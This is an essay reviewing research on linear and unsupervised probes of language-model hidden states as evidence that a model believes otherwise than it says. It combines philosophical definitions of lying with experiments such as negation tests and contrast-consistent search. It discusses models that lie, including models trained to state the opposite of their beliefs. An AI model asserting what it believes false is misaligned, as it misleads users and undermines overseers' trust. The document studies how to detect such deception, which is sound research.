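# Hidden-state probes as evidence that a language model believes otherwise than it says

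## What a lie requires and what a probe measures

A large language model is a program that predicts how a passage will continue, one piece of text at a time. While processing a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers that researchers can record. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts some property of the sentence from those numbers. Several groups have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell were the first to use such results to say that a model "knows when it's lying". Others have since treated a model's output as a lie, or something close to one, when it differs from the probe's prediction. Whether this is right depends on what makes a statement a lie and what a probe measures.

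### The definition of lying

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Researchers hope to use a probe to check the second condition, which the encyclopedia calls the "untruthfulness condition" and which can more plainly be called the "belief condition".

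Suppose a visitor asks a neighbour whether the pharmacy opens on Sundays. The neighbour says yes, but the pharmacy turns out to be shut. If she thought it was open, she made an honest mistake. If she thought it was shut and wanted the visitor out of the way for an hour, she lied. Her words are the same in both cases, so a transcript would not settle which it was. We would have to know what she believed. The same is true of a language model that gives a wrong answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, adds that a model with no beliefs cannot lie under the standard definition. It therefore measures a model's beliefs before it looks for lies.

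Philosophers disagree about how strong the belief has to be. On the traditional definition, the neighbour must believe that the pharmacy is shut. Some philosophers require only that she does not believe what she says, or that she thinks it probably false. If lack of belief is enough, a neighbour who has no idea about the opening hours but says flatly that the pharmacy is open also lies. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* leaves the choice open by requiring only that the speaker "disbelieve" the proposition. The choice may matter for language models, because a model could produce a confident falsehood without any settled state on the matter, and that would count as a lie only if lack of belief is enough.

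Philosophers also disagree about whether a lie must be false. Suppose the neighbour believes that the pharmacy is shut and says that it is open, but it is in fact open because it changed its hours last week. Subjectivists say that she lied, while objectivists say that she tried to lie and failed. The encyclopedia's example comes from a story by Sartre, in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins, but the man is in the cemetery. By the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true.

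In *The Truth about Lying*, Turri and Turri gave ordinary speakers a case like this. Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so to deceive them he says she is at the grocery store, which is where she actually is. When asked a yes-or-no question about whether Jacob had lied or told the truth, 78.3% of the answers were that he had lied. A later experiment offered a choice between "He tried to lie and actually did lie" and "He tried to lie but only thinks he lied", and just 10% chose the first option. When Jacob's statement was false, 90% chose it. Turri and Turri concluded that lying requires saying something false, and that the earlier answers came from people taking Jacob's perspective or voicing disapproval.

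The conclusion has not held up well. Viebahn reports a follow-up by Wiegmann and colleagues, who suspected that participants had read the two options as a question about whether the statement was false. When they added to each option that what Jacob said turned out to be true, a clear majority judged that he had lied. Viebahn thinks this tips the balance "at least somewhat" towards subjectivism, which is probably already the majority view among philosophers. Some work on machines assumes subjectivism without argument. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), a logical model of what speakers do with statements, classes a dishonest statement that happens to be true as a kind of lie, an "erroneous lie".

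Both camps keep the belief condition, but objectivists also require the statement to be false, so they have one more thing to check before concluding that a language model lied. The dispute also affects how to score a lie detector. If subjectivists are right, a model with a mistaken belief can lie by saying something true, so a list of facts is the wrong standard for scoring. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Telling FIBS*. Their probes target what they call knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, which they note can be objectively true.

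### From a sentence to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) briefly describes how the type used for chatbots works. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. At each layer, an operation called attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, also called its activation, and in real models it contains thousands of numbers.

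After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final token's vector alone. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana".

This design explains why researchers usually read the last token. In "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", the hidden states for "Paris", "is" and "in" are identical at every layer because information only flows forward, so no probe could use them to tell the sentences apart. The state at the country's name is the first that can reflect the whole claim. Herrmann and Levinstein give another reason, which is that whatever the model uses to predict the next token has to reach the last position. However, this guarantees only that information relevant to the next token is present there, and the truth of the sentence may not be relevant to what comes next.

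Researchers choose which layer to read by trial and error. Hollinsworth and colleagues took hidden states from six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. For their simplest probes, they used the state at the last token before the end-of-turn marker, trained one probe per layer, and averaged the outputs of the probes that fit the training data well enough.

### The linear probe

The best-studied probe is linear. It is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting cases into two classes, and it takes as input the hidden state at one layer and one token. Its formula is

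p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number called the bias. The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its matching weight. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a toy model's hidden states have two entries instead of thousands. One statement has the hidden state h = (2, −1), and the probe has weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and bias b = −0.5. Then w·h is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, adding the bias gives 2.0, and σ(2.0) ≈ 0.88, so the probe classifies the statement as true. For a statement with the state (−1, 1), w·h + b is −1.5 and σ(−1.5) ≈ 0.18, so the probe classifies it as false.

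Researchers train the probe on statements whose truth they already know. They run the statements through the language model, record the hidden states, and adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The usual penalty for each statement is −ln p if it is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false, and training lowers the total. For the probe above, with p = 0.88, the penalty is about 0.13 if the statement is true and about 2.13 if it is false. The language model itself does not change. States for which w·h + b = 0 get p = 0.5 and form a boundary between the two classes, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. Researchers call a direction like w, along which true and false statements separate, a truth direction.

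The 0.88 is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement belongs with those the researchers labelled true. It is not the model's credence, or degree of belief in the statement, and nothing in the training procedure requires the model itself to compute w·h + b. A reading near 0.5 is even more ambiguous, because the model may have no view or may have one that this probe cannot detect.

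Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring, from a brain scan alone, whether someone believes the claim they are contemplating. A probe likewise receives only the hidden state, not the sentence. But someone reading scans could often be right without detecting belief itself, by detecting something that tends to accompany it in the people scanned, perhaps a sense of familiarity. Herrmann and Levinstein raise the same worry about their own two-dimensional example, in which true and false statements form separate clouds of points. The difference between the clouds might be the model's representation of truth or some other property.

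### The inference from a reading to a lie

Put together, the definition and the method suggest an argument that runs as follows.

1. A probe separates true statements from false ones by the model's hidden states.
2. So the model represents whether those statements are true.
3. That representation is what the model believes.
4. The model outputs the contrary.
5. So the model lies.

Steps 1 and 4 are empirical. We can test step 1 by measuring the probe's accuracy on statements it wasn't trained on, and step 4 by comparing the probe's output with the model's answer on the same proposition.

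Step 2 is partly empirical and partly conceptual. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag to work out what to output. Whether a given model does this is an empirical question, but a successful probe does not answer it, because the probe could find a difference that the model never uses. The claim that a representation must be something the model uses is conceptual.

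Step 3 is mainly conceptual. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's pragmatic test, under which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. The paper contrasts this with a stricter notion that requires an internal structure reflecting the proposition, such as a sentence in an inner language of thought. A hidden state is at least the right kind of place to look for a belief in this stricter sense. On Dennett's test, a probe reading is indirect evidence at best, and a model that keeps contradicting the reading seems, so far, to believe what it says. We could still attribute the belief indicated by the probe if we added that the model wants to mislead, but that motive would need its own evidence. The test is also hard to apply because a model's apparent beliefs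 shift easily with the context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

The usual vocabulary makes step 3 easy to miss. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls a model honest if it recognises what it knows and does not know and faithfully expresses what it knows. Lying, however, is defined in terms of belief, which is not the same as knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. They determine what the models in their study believe using stipulated criteria, such as clear evidence earlier in the conversation, rather than a probe's output.

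Step 5 is also conceptual, since it applies the definition of lying to the results of the earlier steps. The argument has a gap here that no improvement in probes would close, because the definition has conditions other than belief, and steps 1 to 4 do not mention them.

The traditional definition of lying requires a liar only to state the disbelieved proposition, but Viebahn reports wide agreement that the liar must assert it. If a user asks a model for a short story in which a ship's captain insists that the Earth is flat, the captain's line may well contradict a truth probe's reading, but no one has lied, because no one has asserted that the Earth is flat. Even when a model answers a factual question, it is not obvious that the model asserts anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2024) discuss this problem in *AI assertion*. They also consider the possibility that people use AI systems to make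 proxy assertions on their own behalf, in which case the assertion, and perhaps the lie, would belong to a person.

The inference also leaves out the intention to deceive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception by language models on ordinary prompts, measures deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour separately, and counts something as deception only if both are present. A defender of the inference could answer that lying is different from deceiving, and that many philosophers no longer think a liar has to intend to deceive. Viebahn describes a considerable shift towards this view over the last two decades, based on cases of bald-faced lies. In one such case, a student tells the dean he did not cheat, though both know that he did, because the dean punishes only those who confess. The student seems to be lying, even though he has no hope of fooling anyone.

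We think a defender can give this answer, but without the intention to deceive, something else has to separate lies from jokes, irony and lines in a play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no contemporary philosopher defends the view that an untruthful statement is enough by itself to be a lie. Those who drop the intention to deceive instead require the speaker to assert the statement or vouch for its truth. A defender who drops it therefore has to require assertion. Hollinsworth and colleagues do roughly this. They set deceptive intent aside, but they count a response as a knowing falsehood only if it contains asserted statements and the model believes at least one of them to be false.

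## Probes trained on statements labelled true or false

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) guessed that, to predict the next text well, a model needs to represent internally whether the sentence it has just processed is true. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to go on to discuss the other planets. If a model does represent whether a sentence is true, a classifier might be able to detect this in its hidden states.

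### Azaria and Mitchell's experiment

To test the guess, they needed clearly true and clearly false sentences on several unrelated topics. They assembled 6,084: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 stating scientific facts. They used tables to write all but the scientific facts. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a number from another row gives the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. They had two people check the results and dropped 48 facts that at least one checker questioned.

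Azaria and Mitchell ran each sentence through a language model and recorded its hidden states. They mainly used Facebook's OPT-6.7b, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and repeated the test on LLaMA2-7b, which is about the same size. Both models have 32 layers, and they tested hidden states from five of them, ranging from the middle layer to the last.

Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a nonlinear neural network. It passes the hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and a fourth layer outputs a single number between 0 and 1. The network has about 1.1 million adjustable weights, while a logistic regression on the same input has 4,097. With so many weights and so few training sentences, it might have memorised the answers. To check this, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random and trained it again. It then matched the labels of only 62.5%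 of its training sentences, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so it must have found some regularity in the hidden states when trained on the real labels.

As their main safeguard, Azaria and Mitchell trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. A classifier tested on cities had seen no sentences from the cities dataset, so it could not score well by learning facts about geography. At the best of the five layers for each model, average accuracy over the six topics was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities for OPT-6.7b, and from 69% on elements to 92% on cities for LLaMA2-7b. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training text contained more about cities and companies than about elements and most animals.

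OPT-6.7b got 54% right when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a statement was true. The same kind of classifier trained on the outputs of BERT, an older language model, did no better. So the hidden states of OPT-6.7b contained information about truth that its answers to these prompts did not reveal, which could be taken as evidence that the model knew more than it said.

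### Sentences the model generated

A lie detector has to work on statements the model itself generates, so Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b true statements, had it write a sentence to follow each one, and kept the 245 sentences that made a factual claim. Three people checked these on the web and found 48.6% of them true.

The classifier, now trained on all six topics, did much worse here, with accuracy between 56% and 64% depending on the layer. Layer 20, the best for OPT-6.7b in the earlier test, had 60% accuracy. The classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true, which suggested to Azaria and Mitchell that it might be labelling anything plausible as true. When they used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off between "true" and "false" and tested on the rest, the best layer reached 71%. But the cut-off had risen from 0.5 to about 0.88, and finding it required labelled examples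 of the same kind of text they wanted to judge.

Some of the errors may lie in the labels. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. But GPT-4, a much stronger model, matched 84.4% of the same labels after reading only the sentences, with no access to OPT-6.7b's hidden states. It sorted the sentences better than the probe by using its own information, so accuracy at telling true sentences from false ones cannot by itself show that a method detects what OPT-6.7b believed.

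### What the labels recorded

The title of the paper claims that a model's internal state "knows" when the model is lying. Every label in the experiment recorded whether a sentence was true, so the experiment measured neither lying nor belief. Azaria and Mitchell usually put "knows" and "believes" in quotation marks. But they also write that testing on a new topic requires the classifier to extract the model's "internal belief", and they propose that a chatbot could flag its sentences when the classifier detects that the chatbot "believes" them to be false.

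Using such a probe to measure belief requires assuming that the model believed the true statements and disbelieved the false ones. Azaria and Mitchell had some reason to assume this, since they looked for facts that the models were likely to have encountered in training, but they did not check it for each statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the assumption among the flaws of such probing. It adds that a probe with only two classes has to put every statement in one of them, even a statement about something absent from the model's training data.

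Training rewards a probe for matching the labels, regardless of what the model believes. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 sentences and wrong about the other 100. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would score 90%. A probe that scored 95% would look better, but it would have to contradict the model's beliefs on at least 50 sentences.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the problem with someone who forecasts share prices using only tips from an uncle who is always wrong, and so predicts the reverse of whatever he says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle thinks, but they are the opposite of what he thinks. A probe's outputs may likewise be accurate and depend entirely on a model's hidden states without being what the model believes.

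The sentences that OPT-6.7b generated are no better as examples of lying. Nobody had asked the model to deceive or given it a reason to, and it was producing the most probable next word at each step. Azaria and Mitchell attribute such falsehoods to word-by-word generation, which involves no dishonesty. A model commits to each word before choosing the next, so it may begin a sentence that it has no good way to finish. In their example, a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest" is hard to end truthfully.

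### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann asked whether the probes had found a representation of truth. They rebuilt the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, using the same classifier design on hidden states from layer 52, layer 56 and the last layer. They added a large set of statements about capitals, and for each topic and layer they kept the most accurate of ten probes, which would, if anything, overstate the method's accuracy. The probes did well on ordinary statements about a new topic. At the last layer, accuracy ranged from 72% on animals and companies to 97% on capitals, though the statements about capitals overlapped heavily with those about cities.

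They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Someone who believes the first should disbelieve the second, and a probe that measured belief should reflect that. Roughly half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would again score about .5.

| Statements tested | Training statements | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
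|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics, not negated | .826 | .821 | .810 |
| Negated facts | Other topics, not negated | .408 | .373 | .373 |
| Negated facts | All topics, plus negated companies | .526 | .568 | .601 |
| Companies | Other topics, not negated | .722 | .766 | .742 |
| Negated companies | Other topics, not negated | .555 | .460 | .431 |
| Negated companies | All topics, plus negated facts | .567 | .629 | .596 |

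At the last layer, accuracy on scientific facts fell from .826 to .408 when the facts were negated, and accuracy on companies fell from .722 to .555. Five of the six results for probes trained without negations were worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would misclassify the negation of every statement it had classified correctly, so it would score about .17 on negated scientific facts. These probes scored higher than that, so negation affected their output but did not reliably reverse it.

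Levinstein and Herrmann next trained new probes on all the original topics, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies, then tested them on negated scientific facts. The training data thus included the positive version of every test statement, as well as examples of negation on another topic. Accuracy at the last layer was still only .526. When they swapped the two topics, accuracy on negated company statements was .567. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in sentences that differ even slightly.

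Readers of *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version that Levinstein and Herrmann posted on an online forum, objected to the choice of layers. They said that late layers deal more with individual tokens and middle layers more with concepts. Azaria and Mitchell's results for LLaMA2-7b fit this, with accuracy of 83% at the middle layer and 71% at the last. The objection is a good one if the question is whether LLaMA 30b represents truth anywhere, because it may do so at a layer that Levinstein and Herrmann did not probe. The objection does less to support the original inference, that a probe tracks truth if it scores well on a new topic, because probes that scored above 80% on a topic left out of their training data turned out not to track truth.

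### The argument from labels

The negation failure concerns particular probes on a particular model, and Levinstein and Herrmann expected more varied training data to produce better probes. They also gave an argument about any probe trained on labelled statements, which does not depend on the negation failure.

They compare it to a familiar failure in image recognition. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can sort them perfectly by the ground, and will then call a cow on a beach a camel. The cure is to photograph cows on sand. With truth, the cure is harder to apply, because researchers can only use statements that they are able to label. Levinstein and Herrmann list some that they could not: "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices", and the claim that raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour will increase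 unemployment. People dispute these, or they are too vague to settle. What remains is a collection of statements whose truth people can agree on, and in such a collection many other properties coincide with truth or nearly do. A probe might be detecting that a statement is

- true and free of negation,
- true and written in the style of Wikipedia,
- true and commonly believed,
- true and easy to verify online,
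- or accepted by the scientific community.

Training lowers a penalty that depends only on the probe's outputs and the labels. If "true" and "true and commonly believed" give the same label for every statement in the set, a probe for either property gets the same penalty for the same outputs, so training cannot distinguish between the two. Testing on further statements does not help if they were selected in the same way.

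Some rival explanations of what a probe has learned are easy to rule out. Researchers can rule out "true and free of negation" by adding true statements that contain "not", and "true and written in the style of Wikipedia" by adding true statements in casual prose. They can do this because a statement's grammar and style don't affect whether people can label it true or false.

Researchers cannot separate "true" from "true and verifiable" by collecting more data. They would need a statement labelled "true" that is true but that nobody can verify, and nobody can confidently apply that label without verifying the statement.

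A probe trained on these labels may track what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Experts can settle many questions that most people get wrong, so researchers could test for this by including true statements that few people believe and popular misconceptions labelled false. If the probe classified these correctly, that would be evidence against its tracking common belief. It could still be tracking what experts believe or what is found in textbooks, because the researchers would have relied on experts and textbooks for the labels. Using a better authority would not remove this problem, since the labels would still record what that authority accepts.

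Mistaken labels make the problem worse. Levinstein and Herrmann found "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch" among the scientific facts, which is not unambiguously true. If a statement is labelled true but is merely what most people think, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

A truth probe is harder to trust beyond its labelled examples than a thermometer is beyond the temperatures at which it was calibrated. We have a theory of why the liquid in a thermometer expands, but nobody has a comparable theory of why a truth probe works. The probe may have found a representation of common belief rather than of truth. A language model could well have a use for such a representation, because it learns to predict what people write, and what people write depends on what they believe. The distinction matters because a lie detector would be most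 useful on questions that people cannot yet settle, where common belief and the truth may differ.

### Better data and simpler probes

Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave the best reply a few months later, in *The Geometry of Truth*. They blamed much of the earlier trouble on messy data, and built sets of short, unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, with negated versions of the first two. They also replaced the four-layer classifier with linear probes, including a "mass-mean" probe that needs no iterative fitting. It subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the difference as its truth direction.

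They explain the negation failure by suggesting that a model may represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing is with China. A close association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can therefore succeed by detecting association, and will then go wrong on negated ones. If it is trained on both, detecting association no longer helps. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, their probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) likewise found a direction that separates true from false statements with or without "not" in *Truth is Universal*, using data that included Levinstein and Herrmann's negated facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements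 also carry over to sentences joined by "and" or "or".

Marks and Tegmark also showed that the probability of the text alone cannot explain the success of their truth probes. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model they tested assigned the highest probability of any country to "France", which would make the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was −.89. Probes they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than guessing on datasets like this one.

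This reply deals with the negation failure, so it would now be wrong to cite the .408 result as evidence that language models do not represent truth, or that probes cannot cope with the word "not". The improvement seems to come mostly from better data. On the larger models, the different linear probes that Marks and Tegmark tested generalised about equally well, while the choice of training statements made a clear difference. A simple probe does have the advantage of being less able to work out an answer of its own from the hidden state. But if a model has one direction for "true" and another for "true and verifiable", a linear probe can find either.

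The argument from labels still mostly holds. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from related features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They chose undisputed statements to get clean labels, but this makes the distinction harder because the true statements in such a set are also the ones people accept.

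*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used false claims that people of a past era believed. A probe that distinguished these claims from other falsehoods had a direction almost at right angles to that of the truth probe, which suggests that the truth probe was not simply detecting what people of that era believed. The truth probe may still detect what people accept now, and the paper acknowledges that it may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

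The cow-and-camel problem has returned in other forms. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to distinguish the false answers, especially from correct answers given in the same role. They call for training data in which truth is not correlated with the concepts that can be mistaken for it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar confusion between the correct answer and the answer a model is instructed to give. It recommends training on deceptive contexts as well as compliant ones, much as earlier researchers added negated statements. More data can rule out these rival explanations of what a probe detects, but only if researchers have thought of them.

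For detecting lies, the most important question about these probes is whether they detect truth or the model's beliefs. The two coincide on statements that the model gets right, so a probe trained on such statements could be detecting either. To distinguish them, researchers need statements about which the model is mistaken, but they can't use truth labels to determine whether it is mistaken or only saying something false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) looked for independent evidence in the reasoning that models write out before they answer, using 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. Two probes that had worked on models prompted to lie were much less accurate on these models, and Cooney concluded that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

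## Probes trained on consistency without labels

A few months before Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) described a way to train a truth probe without labels. Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid labels because people cannot always supply correct ones. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and a chatbot trained to hold users' attention may produce compelling but false text. Human raters can discourage such falsehoods only when they notice them, which gets harder as the questions get harder. The model might still represent the right answers internally, since truth is useful for many tasks. Burns and colleagues hoped to find this representation, which they called "knowledge" or "beliefs", without having to know the answers themselves.

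Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the method has another advantage, since it does not assume that the model agrees with human labels. Unlike training on labels, it therefore need not penalise a probe for reporting the model's mistaken beliefs.

Burns and colleagues used a rule of logic instead of labels. Exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true. They expected few features in a language model other than truth to obey this rule, so a probe that obeyed it would probably have found truth.

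### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Researchers run both texts through the model and record the hidden state at the last token of each.

The two hidden states differ for at least two reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. A probe that detected only the final word would satisfy the consistency rule perfectly. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the hidden states. They average the states of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. This removes what the "Yes" texts have in common. If about half of them are true, the difference between true and false remains.

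A linear probe then converts each normalised state into a number between 0 and 1. Call its output p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by returning .5 for everything, so the confidence loss penalizes the probe unless one of the outputs is close to 0. The confidence loss alone is not enough either, because a probe could bring it to zero by returning 0 for both texts.

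| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | .5 | 0 | .25 | .25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| .6 | .4 | 0 | .16 | .16 |
| .99 | .01 | 0 | .0001 | .0001 |

To answer a question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and they take a result above .5 as a "Yes".

The last two rows of the table matter for reading the outputs as credences. Suppose the model's credence is .6 that cats are mammals and .4 that they are not. A probe with exactly these outputs would have a loss of .16, while outputs of .99 and .01 would reduce the loss to .0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme answers whatever the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS could at best recover which statements a model believes outright, not how strongly it believes them. A penalty that was lowest for accurate probabilities would have to compare them with the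 correct answers, which would require labels.

The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since outputs of .01 and .99 give the same loss as .99 and .01. A trained probe only sorts the answers into two groups. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of naming the groups and kept the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50%. This step uses the labels of the test questions, but Burns and colleagues also describe a way to name the groups without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so the claim that both are true is also false, and the group the probe puts that claim in is the false one.

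### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about a passage of text. They compared it with the models' zero-shot answers, given when asked directly without any examples. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the zero-shot answers 67.2%. These averages leave out one model, T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets. A logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the hidden states contained much information that CCS missed. On GPT-J, the only one of the six with the design now usual for chatbots, CCS scored 61.7% and the zero-shot answers 56.0%. Changes in the wording of the prompt also affected the accuracy of CCS about half as much as that of the zero-shot answers.

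The result most relevant to lying came from prompts meant to mislead the model. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. A model that imitates its context should then answer wrongly, even if it has the right answer stored. Most of the models were hardly affected, but the zero-shot accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. If CCS had only detected the answer the model was about to give, its accuracy should have fallen too. Burns and colleagues therefore took the result as evidence that CCS can find what a model knows even when the model says something else.

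Further checks by Burns and colleagues make this reading less secure. A series of correct answers had much the same effect as the absurd ones, so they acknowledge that the unfamiliar format, rather than any imitation of falsehoods, may have lowered accuracy. The probe also kept its accuracy only when it used hidden states from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. With hidden states from the decoder, which produces the output, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as for the model's answers. The experiment shows that a model can hold information that its answers fail to reflect, but not that the model was saying what it believed to be false, and Burns and colleagues did not claim this. They wrote that they had not tested CCS on lying or deception because they knew of no suitable set-up, and they suggested it as a future test.

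### A probe that found the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on simpler contrast pairs than most of the original ones, which were long texts with an answer attached. They used plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", taken from the same sets of scientific facts and company statements that they used to test Azaria and Mitchell's probes. The model was again LLaMA 30b.

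The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At layer 56, for example, the average loss was .003 and the accuracy 56.8%. The probe's average output at that layer was .990 for sentences without a negation and .012 for sentences with one. If it returned exactly these values for every pair, the consistency loss would be (1 − .990 − .012)², or .000004, and the confidence loss .012², or .000144. Such a probe would have almost no loss, but it would classify every sentence without a negation as true and every sentence with one as false. Only about half of the sentences without a negation were true, so it would do no better than chance.

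Normalisation was meant to prevent this, and it does stop a linear probe from putting every positive sentence on one side of its boundary and every negated one on the other, because it gives both groups the same average. But the probe behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, and a nonlinear probe can use differences that remain when the averages match. Levinstein and Herrmann say the other versions they tried gave similar results. At layer 52, the probe found something other than negation, with average outputs of .389 and .601. Its loss was still only .013, but its accuracy was 50.2%.

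They agree that better normalisation could probably hide the negation, so the experiment doesn't show that CCS always fails on simple sentences. Schouten and Bloem obtained accuracies of 99% or more with CCS on statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish words, using a middle layer of Llama-2-7b. On two harder datasets, COPA and RTE, they got between 48% and 59%. The replication does show that a probe can satisfy the training objective almost perfectly without detecting truth, so a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found it.

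### What the rule leaves open

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no amount of tuning would fix the underlying problem, because properties other than truth obey the same rule. The probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to 1. This holds for "x is true" and "x is false", but also for "x is true and commonly believed" and its negation, "x is false or not commonly believed". Any other property could take the place of "commonly believed". Checking the other laws of probability would rule out some properties, but truth would not be the only one left.

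The consistency loss in CCS penalizes a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed", provided that the data include truths that few people believe. CCS applies the same probe to a statement and its negation. If the statement is true but few people believe it, the probe outputs 0 for both, because the statement isn't commonly believed and its negation is false. The consistency loss is then 1. On questions where most people take one side or the other, the loss does not penalize a probe that tracks "most people believe this", since a majority that believes a statement will disbelieve its negation. Nor does it penalize a probe that tracks the opinions of a consistent person. Coherence is one of the standards philosophers set for belief, but a model that represents several people's opinions could have several coherent sets of them, and at most one would be its own.

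Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by reporting any yes-or-no property of the questions. If h assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example by whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can return p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its consistency loss is then (1 − h − (1 − h))² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's answer to each question is h.

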